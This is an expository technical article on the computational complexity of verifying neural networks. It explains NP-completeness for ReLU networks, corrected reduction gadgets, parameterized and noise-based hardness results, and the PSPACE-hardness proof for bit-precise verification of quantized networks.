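# The computational complexity of verifying quantized neural networks bit by bit

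## What a quantized network computes and what it means to verify it

A neural network is a function built from layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. In most of the networks treated here, that function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns its input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Neural networks traditionally run on 32-bit floating-point numbers. Quantization converts these numbers to small integers, often of 4 to 8 bits, and adds a rounding step after every layer. Arithmetic on small integers saves memory, energy and time, so quantization is standard for phones and embedded devices. For example, Tesla built its Autopilot Hardware 3.0 to run 8-bit quantized networks.

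Verifying a network means proving that it has some property for every allowed input, for instance that no slight change to a photograph of a stop sign makes the network classify it as a speed limit sign. Most verification tools prove this for an idealized ReLU network with exact arithmetic. Bit-precise verification proves it for the rounded integers that the hardware actually produces. Its computational complexity describes how the time or memory needed to decide whether the property holds grows as the network and its numbers get larger.

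### One neuron in integers

Take a neuron with integer inputs x₁, …, xₙ, integer weights w₁, …, wₙ, an integer bias b, a shift c and a cut-off N. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, define its output y in three steps:

1. Weighted sum: s = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b
2. Shift: t = ⌊s / 2^c⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down to an integer
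3. Clamp: y = max(0, min(2^N − 1, t))

The sum is exact. A product of two k-bit numbers needs up to 2k bits and a long sum needs a few more, so the hardware usually adds in a 32-bit register and then shortens the result. The other two steps, the shift and the clamp, lose information. The shift moves all bits c places to the right and drops the lowest c. The clamp sets negative values to 0, as the ReLU does, and reduces values above 2^N − 1, the largest number that fits in N bits, to 2^N − 1.

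For example, suppose the idealized neuron computes ReLU(0.75x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 0.25), and the quantized neuron represents inputs, weights and outputs as whole numbers of quarters, so that 3 stands for 0.75. The weights become 3 and 2. Each product of a weight and an input is then in sixteenths, so the bias, which is added before the shift, must also be in sixteenths and becomes −4. A shift of c = 2 converts the sum back to quarters. With N = 4, the output is an integer from 0 to 15, representing values from 0 to 3.75.

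The inputs 0.75 and 1.25 are stored as 3 and 5. The sum is 9 + 10 − 4 = 15, the shift gives ⌊15/4⌋ = 3, and the clamp leaves 3 unchanged, so the output represents 0.75. The idealized neuron returns 0.9375. The weights, bias and inputs are all stored exactly as integers, so the entire difference comes from rounding in the shift.

| Stored inputs | Sum s | After the shift | Output y | Value of y | Idealized neuron |
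|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 5 | 15 | 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.9375 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 0, 0 | −4 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 15, 15 | 71 | 17 | 15 | 3.75 | 4.4375 |

In the second row, the idealized ReLU gives a positive output while the quantized neuron outputs zero. In the last row, the quantized neuron's output is capped at its maximum value. A requirement such as "on inputs 0.75 and 1.25 the output is at least 0.9" holds for only one of the two neurons.

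The same mismatch occurs in whole networks. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner showed in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* that a property can hold for the real-valued network and fail for its quantized version, or the reverse. Even when it fails for both, a counterexample for one may not be a counterexample for the other. Proving or disproving a property of the real-valued network therefore doesn't determine whether it holds for the quantized one.

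The details of the arithmetic also matter, and papers differ on them. Giacobbe and colleagues add the bias after the shift, which makes no difference if the bias is a multiple of 2^c, as −4 is above. But their formula rounds towards zero, while the right shift that implements it rounds down. With a weighted sum of −1, a shift of 2 and a bias of 1 added afterwards, rounding towards zero gives 0 + 1 = 1, and rounding down gives −1 + 1 = 0.

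*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) uses a more general definition that covers both fixed-point and floating-point numbers. It defines a fixed-width arithmetic as a finite set of representable numbers with a rounding rule and an overflow rule, both applied after every addition and multiplication. Different rules can give different outputs, so "bit-precise" always means precise relative to one stated arithmetic. In the example neuron, stored inputs of 1 and 3 give 1 if one rounds down once at the end (s = 5), but 0 if one rounds down after each operation, because each product loses its fractional part before the two are added.

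### The verification question and its complement

A verification problem consists of a condition φ on the inputs, a network f, and a condition ψ on the outputs. The property to verify is that ψ(f(x)) is true for every input x in the network's format that satisfies φ. For robustness of a digit classifier, φ might require every pixel to be within ε of its value in a particular picture of a 9, and ψ would require the output neuron for 9 to have the largest value.

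Solvers usually answer the counterexample query, which asks whether there is an input x such that φ(x) is true, f(x) = y, and ψ(y) is false. The property holds exactly when the answer is no. The field's standard file format, described in *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), works the same way. A query is satisfiable if some input makes all its assertions true, and a solver returns either such an input or the verdict that none exists. Version 2.0 also requires each query to declare the type of number involved. Declaring the type "real" explicitly permits the solver to treat the network as a function over the real numbers, with the acknowledged risk that the verdict is wrong for the network as executed. Version 1.0 could not distinguish a query about the real-valued function from one about the network as executed.

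Theorists phrase the query as a reachability problem. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) defines this as deciding, given a network, an input specification and an output specification, whether some input satisfies the first specification and produces an output that satisfies the second. For safety, the output specification describes the forbidden outputs. Claims that "verification" is NP-complete are nearly always about this query, and the property being verified is its complement. The distinction matters only for some complexity classes, as explained below.

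### Linear and bit-vector specifications

How hard the query is depends partly on the language available for φ and ψ. Two languages dominate.

A linear specification is a conjunction of linear inequalities, so all of them must hold. Each inequality compares a weighted sum of variables with a constant. For example, y₃ − y₉ ≥ 0 means that the output score for 3 is at least the score for 9. A 9 is misread if the score for 0 *or* 1 *or* any other wrong digit reaches the score for 9. Because this condition is a disjunction, checking it with linear specifications takes nine counterexample queries, one for each wrong digit. The property holds if all nine answers are no.

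A bit-vector specification treats each number as a string of bits. Its terms are built from variables and constants with bitwise AND, OR and NOT. Its formulas are equalities between whole strings, combined with the usual logical connectives. For a four-bit output y, the formula y & 0001 = 0000 holds exactly when the last bit of y is 0, so it specifies that y is even. No linear specification over y can express this, because the solutions of linear inequalities in one variable form an interval, so if 0 and 2 satisfy them, 1 does too.

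In the other direction, this bit-vector language has no addition or "less than", so Henzinger and colleagues have the network do the arithmetic. To test whether a₁y₁ + … + aₘyₘ + b ≥ 0, they add an output neuron with weights a₁, …, aₘ and bias b. In two's complement, the usual format for signed integers, the leftmost bit of a k-bit number is 1 if the number is negative and 0 otherwise. A right shift by k − 1 places leaves only that sign bit, with zeros in front of it, so the inequality becomes the bit-level test that the extra neuron outputs 0.

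With eight bits, −4 is 11111100, and a right shift by seven places gives 00000001. The number 4 is 00000100, and the same shift gives 00000000. This trick requires a shift that fills the vacated places with zeros. The shift in the neuron equations above instead rounds −4/128 down to −1, which the clamp then raises to 0. The test would therefore fail, because negative and non-negative sums would both give 0.

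To fix this, we can negate the weights and the bias, leave out the shift and set N = 1. The neuron then computes max(0, min(1, −s)), where s is the original sum. Since s is an integer, this is 1 if s is negative and 0 otherwise, assuming the register is wide enough for −s.

A bit-vector specification can express any Boolean combination of linear inequalities over the outputs, using one such neuron per inequality. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that people mostly want to verify such combinations in practice, and that the specification language is strictly more expressive. This extra expressive power matters a great deal for the complexity results.

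### NP, PSPACE and NEXPTIME

Complexity theory classifies yes-or-no problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the length of the input. "Polynomial" means bounded by some fixed power of that length, such as n² or n³ for an input of length n. The class P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and these are usually considered efficiently solvable.

NP contains the problems whose yes-answers have a short certificate that one can check in polynomial time. The standard example is SAT, the problem of deciding whether a Boolean formula, built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not", has an assignment that makes it true. An assignment is quick to check, though finding one may take long. A natural way to show that the counterexample query is in NP is to use the bad input as the certificate and check it by running the network on it and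 looking at the output. This works only if the bad input has a short description, which Sälzer and Lange point out is not obvious over the real numbers.

PSPACE contains the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation runs. The standard example is deciding whether a quantified Boolean formula (QBF) is true, where "for all" and "there exists" bind the variables. The formula "for all u there exists e such that e differs from u" is true because the value of e can depend on u, but it becomes false if the two quantifiers are swapped. An algorithm can evaluate such a formula by trying both values of each variable in turn and reusing its memory. This may take about 2^n rounds for n variables, but it needs little memory.

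NEXPTIME is the exponential version of NP, in which a certificate may be exponentially long and may take exponential time to check. Kovásznai, Fröhlich and Biere, in *On the Complexity of Fixed-Size Bit-Vector Logics with Binary Encoded Bit-Width*, work with a typical NEXPTIME problem, a variant of QBF in which each "there exists" variable has its own list of the "for all" variables it may depend on.

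A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time translation that turns every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer, so a fast method for B would also give a fast method for A. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. SAT is NP-complete and QBF is PSPACE-complete. Hardness is only a lower bound, so a PSPACE-hard problem may be much harder than any problem in PSPACE.

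The complexity class can depend on whether the problem is to find a counterexample or to prove the property. If the counterexample query is NP-complete, then proving the property is complete for coNP, the class of complements of NP problems, and nobody knows whether coNP equals NP. A counterexample is a short certificate that the property fails, but there may be no comparably short certificate that it holds. For PSPACE the two versions are equally hard, since an algorithm limited only in memory can flip its final answer. NEXPTIME, like NP, is not known to equal its complement class, so the two versions may again differ in difficulty.

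Every problem in NP is in PSPACE, and every problem in PSPACE is in NEXPTIME. Researchers have proved that NP and NEXPTIME differ, so at least one of these inclusions is strict, but nobody has proved which. NP could still equal PSPACE, though almost no specialist believes it does.

Even P ≠ NP is still a conjecture, according to *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), a blog post from 24 November. The post reports proofs by Anthropic and OpenAI of an algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP, but that result concerns computing polynomials with additions and multiplications and does not separate the classes used here.

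Henzinger and colleagues conclude from PSPACE-hardness that verifying quantized networks is harder than an NP-complete problem. This assumes that NP and PSPACE differ, which is very likely but unproven. NEXPTIME-hardness would support the same conclusion without an unproven assumption, because NEXPTIME-hard problems are provably outside NP.

### How the width is written down

All of these classes measure resources against the length of the input, so it matters what counts as input. Kovásznai and colleagues wrote a formula to check whether x + y can ever differ from y + x, where x and y are bit-vectors a million bits wide. The file is 138 bytes long. They had the solver Boolector, with most of its simplifications switched off, translate the formula into a circuit of single-bit operations, the usual first step before running a SAT solver. The circuit took 103 megabytes, and the Boolean formula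 made from it took 1 gigabyte. Widening the variables to ten million bits adds two bytes to the file, and at that size their tools failed.

The cause is the notation. Binary encoding, like decimal, writes a width of n bits in about log n symbols, while unary encoding uses about n symbols, one for each bit. In the size measure that Fröhlich, Kovásznai and Biere use in *More on the Complexity of Quantifier-Free Fixed-Size Bit-Vector Logics with Binary Encoding*, a million-bit variable has size 22, compared with about a million in unary.

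Under unary encoding, the translation into a circuit is polynomial, and deciding whether a formula with the common bit-vector operations has a solution is NP-complete. Under binary encoding, the circuit can be exponentially larger than the formula, and the same problem is NEXPTIME-complete, although restricting the shifts that formulas may use lowers the complexity.

Both encodings arise naturally in neural networks, and Alsmann and colleagues distinguish the two cases. In the first, the network is already on its hardware with quantized weights. Each n-bit weight takes up n bits of the problem description, so the width cannot be much larger than the description, just as with unary encoding. In the second, someone imports a network with exact rational weights and specifies the width at which to run it as an ordinary number. A width of one million adds only seven digits to the problem, but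 makes every neuron value a million bits long. A bad input is still a certificate, but writing it out can take exponentially more space than the problem description, so the easy argument for membership in NP fails.

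## Why verifying idealized ReLU networks is NP-complete

An idealized ReLU network is linear except at its ReLUs, each of which either passes on its weighted sum or outputs zero. Fixing which of these two modes each ReLU is in makes the whole network a linear function, so the counterexample query with linear specifications is in NP. The two modes can also encode a Boolean formula, which makes the query NP-hard.

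### The activation pattern as certificate

An activation pattern has one bit per ReLU, 1 for active and 0 for a ReLU that outputs zero. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, use it as the certificate that a counterexample exists. Checking a given pattern takes three steps:

1. For each ReLU with weighted sum s and output y, write down "s ≥ 0 and y = s" if its bit is 1, and "s ≤ 0 and y = 0" if its bit is 0.
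2. Add the linear inequalities that describe the allowed inputs and the forbidden outputs.
3. Decide whether any real numbers satisfy all of these conditions at once.

Step 3 is a linear program about as long as the query, so it can be solved in polynomial time. Any solution contains an input on which the network follows the pattern and gives a forbidden output. Conversely, running the network on a counterexample produces a pattern, and the values computed during the run solve that pattern's linear program. If a sum is exactly 0, either bit works because the ReLU outputs 0 in both cases.

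Take a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and the output y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), which is the distance between x₁ and x₂. Suppose an output of 0.9 or more is forbidden. There are four patterns:

| Pattern | Condition on the inputs | Output | Can the output reach 0.9? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | x₁ ≥ x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | yes, at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 |
| 0, 1 | x₁ ≤ x₂ | x₂ − x₁ | yes, at x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 |
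| 1, 1 | x₁ = x₂ | 0 | no |
| 0, 0 | x₁ = x₂ | 0 | no |

One activation pattern that allows a counterexample is enough to show that the property fails, but proving that it holds requires ruling out all 2^n patterns of the n ReLUs.

Sälzer and Lange (2022) extend this argument to any activation function made of finitely many linear pieces, with the certificate recording which piece each neuron uses. The specification can also contain disjunctions, because the certificate can record which alternative holds. The nine queries for a misread 9 could therefore be combined into one, and the problem would still be in NP.

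### Why the input is a less natural certificate

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a solver tested on aircraft collision-avoidance networks. Its appendix contains the first published argument that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, which uses the bad input itself as the certificate.

Sälzer and Lange found a gap in the argument, which doesn't limit the length of this input. A real number may have no finite description, and although a fraction always has one, its numerator and denominator can be arbitrarily long.

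The values can become very large. In a chain of n neurons that each divide by 3, an output of 1 requires an input of 3^n. This number grows exponentially with n but takes only about 1.6n bits to write down, so the input is still a short certificate. This example leaves open whether a short certificate always exists.

If a linear program with rational coefficients has a solution, it has one whose length is polynomial in the length of the program. This is because some solution also solves a system of linear equations picked from the constraints. By Cramer's rule, each of its coordinates is a quotient of two determinants, and the length of a determinant is polynomial in the length of its entries. Applied to the linear program for a counterexample's activation pattern, this shows that every query with a counterexample has a short one. Katz and colleagues were therefore right that the input works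 as a certificate, but the proof that it is short uses the activation pattern.

The pattern has no such problem, since its length is the number of ReLUs. It also locates the difficulty. Sälzer and Lange conclude that the guessing in the NP algorithm concerns the ReLUs and not the input values, and a tractable case follows at once. With k ReLUs there are 2^k linear programs to solve, so the query takes polynomial time if k stays below a fixed bound, however many inputs and purely linear neurons the network has. (It even does so if k grows like the logarithm of the size of the query.)

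A quantized network has inputs of fixed width, so the length of an input used as a certificate is not a concern. But because the arithmetic is rounded, fixing the activation pattern no longer leaves a linear program.

### From a formula to a network

For hardness, one has to translate some NP-complete problem into counterexample queries. Katz and colleagues chose 3SAT, the version of SAT in which the formula is a conjunction of clauses and each clause joins three literals with "or". A literal is a variable or its negation. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and consists of small subnetworks called gadgets. This is the version that Sälzer and Lange repaired:

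| Gadget | Computes | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| not | 1 − x | swaps 0 and 1 |
| or | 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) | gives 1 if at least one of three 0/1 inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise |
| and | y₁ + … + yₘ | equals m exactly when all m clauses give 1 |
| bool | ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½ | equals 0 exactly when x is 0 or 1 |

The not gadget is linear, so it needs no ReLU. The or gadget needs one to cap the value of each clause at 1, so that a clause with three true literals counts no more than a clause with one. If the network only added up the literals, the extra true literals in one clause could make up for a false clause in the total.

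The and gadget adds the clause outputs, and the output specification requires the sum to be exactly m. Since no clause contributes more than 1, the sum is m only if every clause contributes 1. In the bool gadget, the outputs of the two ReLUs sum to the distance between x and ½, which on the real line equals ½ at exactly two points, 0 and 1.

An example is the formula (a ∨ b ∨ c) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ c), where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The first clause becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c). In the second, the not gadgets replace a by 1 − a and b by 1 − b, which gives 1 − ReLU(a + b − c − 1). The specification requires the clause outputs to sum to 2 and the bool gadget of each variable to output 0.

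| a, b, c | a ∨ b ∨ c | ¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ c | Total | bool gadgets | Meets the specification? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0, 0, 0 | yes |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | no |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | no |
| ½, ½, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −½, −½, 0 | no |

Every satisfying assignment is an input that meets the specification. Conversely, the bool gadgets force any input that meets the specification to consist of zeros and ones, and the total forces it to make every clause true. So the formula is satisfiable exactly when the query has a counterexample. For n variables and m clauses, the network needs only 2n + m ReLUs, so the translation takes polynomial time.

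The construction contains neurons with no activation function, but many real networks apply ReLU throughout their hidden layers. Sälzer and Lange remove these neurons by replacing each value v with ReLU(v) − ReLU(−v), which equals v.

### Forcing a real input to be 0 or 1

The last row of the table shows why the translation needs the bool gadget. The input ½, ½, 0 is not a truth assignment, yet both clauses give 1. This would do no harm for that formula, because it is satisfiable. But no assignment satisfies (a ∨ a ∨ a) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬a ∨ ¬a), and at a = ½ both of its clauses still compute 1 − ReLU(1 − 3/2) = 1, so the total is 2. The same happens for any a from ⅓ to ⅔. Without the bool gadget, the translation would therefore turn an unsatisfiable formula into a query with a counterexample.

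The input specification can't rule out values between 0 and 1, since linear inequalities that allow 0 and 1 also allow ½. So the network has to use its nonlinearity to separate 0 and 1 from the values between them.

In the 2017 version, Katz and colleagues tried to do this approximately. They chose a small number ε, limited x to the range from 0 to 1, and computed z = ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε). They required z to lie between 0 and ε, and claimed that this happens only if x is within ε of 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange refute this with x = 2ε, where both ReLUs output 0, so z is 0, which is allowed. In fact, for ε up to ½, every x from 0 to 1 meets the requirement, so the gadget excludes nothing. The reduction therefore treats the contradictory formula above as satisfiable, with a = ½.

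Raising the lower limit for z from 0 to ε/2 repairs the reduction, since z drops below ε/2 whenever x is more than ε/2 from both ends. Sälzer and Lange report that a 2021 extended version of the Reluplex paper repairs the reduction but not the gap in the membership argument. They also found a related fault in a 2018 proof by Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska, which uses the signs of numbers as truth values. The signs of two numbers don't always determine the sign of their sum. For example, adding 2 to −3 gives −1, but adding 2 to −1 gives 1.

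The gadget is easy to get wrong. The summary of the proof by Alsmann and colleagues states it incorrectly, though this does not cast doubt on the theorem. It prints ½ − x in both inner ReLUs and puts another ReLU around the whole expression. Correcting the inner term is not enough, because the expression is never positive for x between 0 and 1, so the outer ReLU would return 0 for every such x. Flipping the sign inside the outer ReLU, which gives ½ minus the distance between x and ½, solves this as long as the input specification keeps x between 0 and 1.

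### How small the hard networks can be

The query mostly remains hard even for simple networks. Sälzer and Lange need only one hidden layer and one output because they merge all the gadgets into a single sum. For each variable they add ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½), and for each clause they subtract ReLU(1 − the sum of its literals). The inputs range from 0 to 1, and the output specification is y = n/2.

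The variable terms add up to at most n/2, and reach it only if every input is 0 or 1. The clause terms can only lower the total, and on 0/1 inputs a clause lowers it exactly when it is false. So y = n/2 only if the inputs are a 0/1 assignment that satisfies every clause. The contradictory formula has one variable, so its target is ½. At a = ½ the output is 0, and at a = 0 or a = 1 one false clause lowers the output from ½ to −½.

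The query remains NP-hard even for networks whose weights and biases all come from {−c, 0, d}, for any positive rational numbers c and d. Sälzer and Lange prove this with a different, eight-layer network, in which the two truth values are 1/c and −d/c². These are the only zeros of the expression d − c·ReLU(−cx) − c·ReLU(dx), which replaces the bool gadget. The query remains NP-hard even without the value 0 if c = d and the input specification may link several inputs in one inequality.

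*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) mentions in a remark a construction that needs no bool gadget. It gives each vertex of a graph an input between 0 and 1 and, for each edge, uses the two-ReLU network from the beginning of this section to compute the distance between the inputs of the edge's two vertices. The output is the sum of these distances. With all other inputs fixed, the sum is a convex function of each input, so that input can be moved to at least one of 0 and 1 without lowering the sum. The sum therefore reaches its maximum at some assignment of 0s and 1s, where it equals the number of edges between the vertices at 0 and the vertices at 1. The output can reach k exactly when some division of the vertices into two groups cuts at least k edges, and deciding whether such a division exists is the NP-complete problem MAX-CUT. The network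 has one hidden layer and one output, and its parameters are all −1, 0 or 1.

### Few inputs, noisy weights and uncertain weights

All of these constructions let the number of inputs grow with the formula or the graph. If the input dimension d is fixed, far fewer activation patterns can occur, because each ReLU in the first hidden layer switches on or off at a hyperplane, and n hyperplanes cut d-dimensional space into at most about n^d regions. For example, 100 ReLUs with two inputs create at most 5,051 regions, compared with 2^100 conceivable patterns.

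*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that lists the network's linear regions layer by layer and solves linear programs on each. A network with h hidden layers of at most n neurons and input dimension d has at most about n^(hd) regions, so verification takes polynomial time if both the depth and the input dimension are fixed.

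The exponent is a problem because an image classifier with hundreds of pixels has a d in the hundreds. There is little room for improvement under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3SAT with n variables needs time exponential in n. Froese and colleagues prove that, if the hypothesis holds, the exponent has to grow in proportion to d, even with a single hidden layer.

The proof uses a graph whose vertices have k colours. The task is to find one vertex of each colour such that all of them are connected to each other. The network has only k inputs, one for each colour, and the value of each input encodes the choice of a vertex of that colour. The output reaches its highest possible value, k + k(k − 1)/2, exactly when the chosen vertices are all connected to each other. The query remains NP-hard when the input dimension is fixed but the depth is unlimited, even for networks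 with a single input.

The hardness of verification doesn't appear to depend on exact coincidences in the weights, although a requirement like y = n/2 looks fragile because a tiny change to the weights would break it. Soltanalian adds random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2^−11, about 0.0005, to every weight and bias. He proves that no exact verifier has polynomial expected running time on the noisy versions of every network, unless randomized algorithms can solve all problems in NP in polynomial time. This holds even for networks with one hidden layer and at most three inputs per hidden neuron.

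The proof uses a wide margin instead of an exact target. It starts from 3SAT formulas with m clauses that are either satisfiable or have at least m/10 false clauses under every assignment. Telling these two cases apart is still NP-hard. The network's maximum output is m/3 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 3m/10 if it is not. This gap grows with m, and so does the combined effect of the noise, but the noise is small enough that it changes the answer with probability at most e^(−m/8). The result is about the worst choice of network before noise is added, so it doesn't show that trained networks are typically hard to verify.

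The analysis so far treats the weights as known, but *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) also considers weights that are uncertain within some tolerance. The query then contains products of unknowns, so fixing an activation pattern no longer makes it linear. Deciding the query becomes complete for ∃ℝ, the class of problems that reduce to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This class contains NP and lies inside PSPACE. The hardness holds for arbitrarily tight tolerances, and even for networks without ReLUs.

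## The proof that bit-precise verification is PSPACE-hard

The counterexample query is still NP-hard for quantized networks, because the reduction from 3SAT also works in integer arithmetic. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2021) proves a higher lower bound: verifying a quantized network is PSPACE-hard if the condition on the outputs can be any bit-vector specification.

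The theorem applies to networks whose neurons compute a weighted sum, shift it and clamp the result. It holds even for queries that allow every input in the network's format. The problem description gives widths, shifts and constants in binary. The theorem proves only a lower bound and does not establish whether the problem is in PSPACE.

Henzinger and colleagues sketch the proof in their conference paper and give it in full in the appendix of their technical report. They translate a quantified Boolean formula (QBF) into a network and an output formula. The QBF is true exactly when some input to the network makes the output formula true. The output formula describes the forbidden outputs, so the property holds exactly when the QBF is false. This reversal does not affect the hardness result, because PSPACE is closed under complement.

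### One bit for every case

A counterexample query can express only that some input violates the property, but a quantified Boolean formula (QBF) can also contain variables quantified by "for all". The proof handles these variables by giving each combination of their values its own bit and testing all the bits at once.

Take the formula "for all x₁ there exists x₂ such that for all x₃: (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₃)". It is true. If x₁ is 0, the first clause requires x₂ = 1. If x₁ is 1, then x₂ has to be 0, because otherwise x₃ = 0 would make the second clause false. The universal variables, which are the ones after "for all", are x₁ and x₃. They have four combinations of values:

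| Variable | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | As a string |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0101 |
| x₃ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0011 |
| x₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1010 |

Every formula with two universal variables gives them the same two strings that x₁ and x₃ have here. The string for x₂ records a choice. Since x₂ comes after x₁ and before x₃, its value can depend only on x₁, so it must be the same in cases 1 and 3, and the same in cases 2 and 4. The choice is therefore a truth table with two entries, one for x₁ = 0 and one for x₁ = 1. Here the table is 10, and the string is this table written twice.

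In general, k universal variables have 2^k combinations of values, so each variable becomes a string of 2^k bits. An existential variable (one after "there exists") with u universal variables before it has a truth table of 2^u entries. A QBF is true exactly when some choice of tables for the existential variables makes the part without quantifiers true for every combination of universal values. This is purely an existence question, like a counterexample query, but the tables may be exponentially long.

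Bitwise operations then test all the cases together. The bitwise OR of 0101 and 1010 evaluates x₁ ∨ x₂ in four cases at once. Writing the operation takes the same number of symbols however long the strings are.

The translation is polynomial only because the bit width is written in binary. A network for a formula with 100 universal variables needs neurons that are 2^100 bits wide, a number with only 31 decimal digits. In unary, the width alone would take 2^100 symbols. An 8-bit network has room for the cases of just three universal variables.

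The order of the cases also matters. The first universal variable changes at every position, the second at every second position, the third at every fourth, and so on. With three universal variables, the strings are 01010101, 00110011 and 00001111. The values of the first u universal variables repeat every 2^u positions, so the network only needs to copy a truth table that depends on those variables. In the opposite order, it would have to stretch each entry of the table into a run of equal bits, which shifting and adding whole strings doesn't do.

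### What the neurons can do to a string

Every neuron in the construction has the cut-off N = 2^k. Its output is an integer from 0 to 2^(2^k) − 1, and these integers correspond exactly to the strings of 2^k bits. All weights are 1, −1 or 0 and all biases are 0.

A neuron with one input, weight 1 and shift c moves the string c places to the right. Zeros fill the places on the left, and the last c bits disappear. With a shift of 0, the neuron passes its input on unchanged. The network can use such neurons to carry inputs and intermediate values to the output layer, where the output formula can check them, so the proof doesn't need an input condition.

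A neuron with two inputs and weights of 1 adds two bit strings as integers. If the strings never have a 1 in the same position, there are no carries and the sum is their bitwise OR.

A short network can't produce a long string from short inputs. A bias of 2^k bits would take exponentially long to write down, and each layer lengthens the numbers it receives by only about the length of its weights. The long strings therefore have to be inputs, and since every input is allowed, the output formula has to reject the wrong ones.

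### The all-ones string

The other gadgets need a string of 2^k ones. One input, x_g, is supposed to be this string. The gadget that checks it has three neurons, each with x_g as its only input:

- y has shift 0, so it equals x_g.
- y′ has shift 2^k − 1, which leaves only the leftmost bit of x_g.
- y″ has shift 1, so each of its bits equals the bit of x_g one place to the left.

The output formula requires y′ = 1 and y″ & y = y″. The first condition requires the leftmost bit of x_g to be 1. The second requires y to have a 1 wherever y″ does, so every 1 in x_g before the last position is immediately followed by another 1. Together they force every bit of x_g to be 1.

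With four bits, the input 1011 satisfies the first condition but fails the second, because y″ is 0101 and 0101 & 1011 is 0001. The input 1111 gives y″ = 0111 and satisfies both.

The appendix gives the second condition as ¬y″ ∨ y. Read literally, this is a string, not a statement that can be true or false. The argument after it makes clear that the proof requires the equation above.

The check is also more elaborate than necessary. Henzinger and colleagues introduce it because writing out 2^k ones in the output formula would take exponential space. But the specification language has bitwise NOT, so the condition y = ~0 would be enough, where ~0, the complement of the constant 0, is the string of ones. Kovásznai and colleagues wrote the string this way in 2012. The string still has to be an input, because the gadgets for the variables use it inside the network.

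### The fixed pattern of a universal variable

The string for a universal variable preceded by u others consists of blocks, each with 2^u zeros followed by 2^u ones. The gadget makes one block at the left end and then copies it until the string is full.

The block is the difference between two shifted copies of the all-ones string. The first copy is shifted by 2^u, so it has 2^u zeros followed by ones. Only the first 2^u of those ones should remain, so the second copy, which is subtracted, must cancel the rest. It therefore starts with 2^u + 2^u = 2^(u+1) zeros, which means it is shifted by 2^(u+1).

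For x₁ in the example, u is 0 and the shifts are 1 and 2. The subtraction is 0111 − 0011 = 0100, or 7 − 3 = 4 in integers. For x₃, u is 1 and the shifts are 2 and 4. Shifting a four-bit string by four places leaves 0, so the result is 0011 − 0000 = 0011, which already fills the whole width.

Each copying step doubles the number of blocks. One neuron passes the string on unchanged, a second shifts it right by the length of the part already filled, and a third adds the two. The first block has length 2^(u+1) and the filled part doubles in length with each step, so the shift in step j is 2^(u+j). The string is full after k − u − 1 steps.

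For x₁, one step with a shift of 2 turns 0100 into 0100 + 0001 = 0101. With three universal variables, the first of them needs two steps:

| Step | Shift | String before | Shifted string | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 01000000 | 00010000 | 01010000 |
| 2 | 4 | 01010000 | 00000101 | 01010101 |

The shifted copy is always added to positions that hold zeros, so there are no carries, and the bits that drop off the right end are always zeros. The rounding in the shift changes a value only when a gadget shifts the all-ones string. The proof depends on rounding down in that case, because rounding 15/2 up to 8 would give 1000 instead of 0111.

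### The truth table of an existential variable

Each existential variable has its own network input z. If u universal variables come before the existential variable, the first 2^u bits of z hold its truth table and the remaining bits should be 0.

The output formula, not the gadget, rules out 1s in z after the end of the table. The gadget shifts the all-ones string by 2^u to get a mask h with 2^u zeros followed by ones, and sends both z and h to the output layer. The output formula then requires z = z & ~h, which is true exactly when z has no 1 after the end of the table.

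Copying then works as before, except that the piece to copy has length 2^u instead of 2^(u+1). The shift in step j is 2^(u+j−1), and filling the string takes k − u steps.

For x₂ in the example, u is 1. The table 10 enters as z = 1000, and the mask is 0011. The input passes the check because 1000 & 1100 = 1000. One copying step with a shift of 2 gives 1000 + 0010 = 1010.

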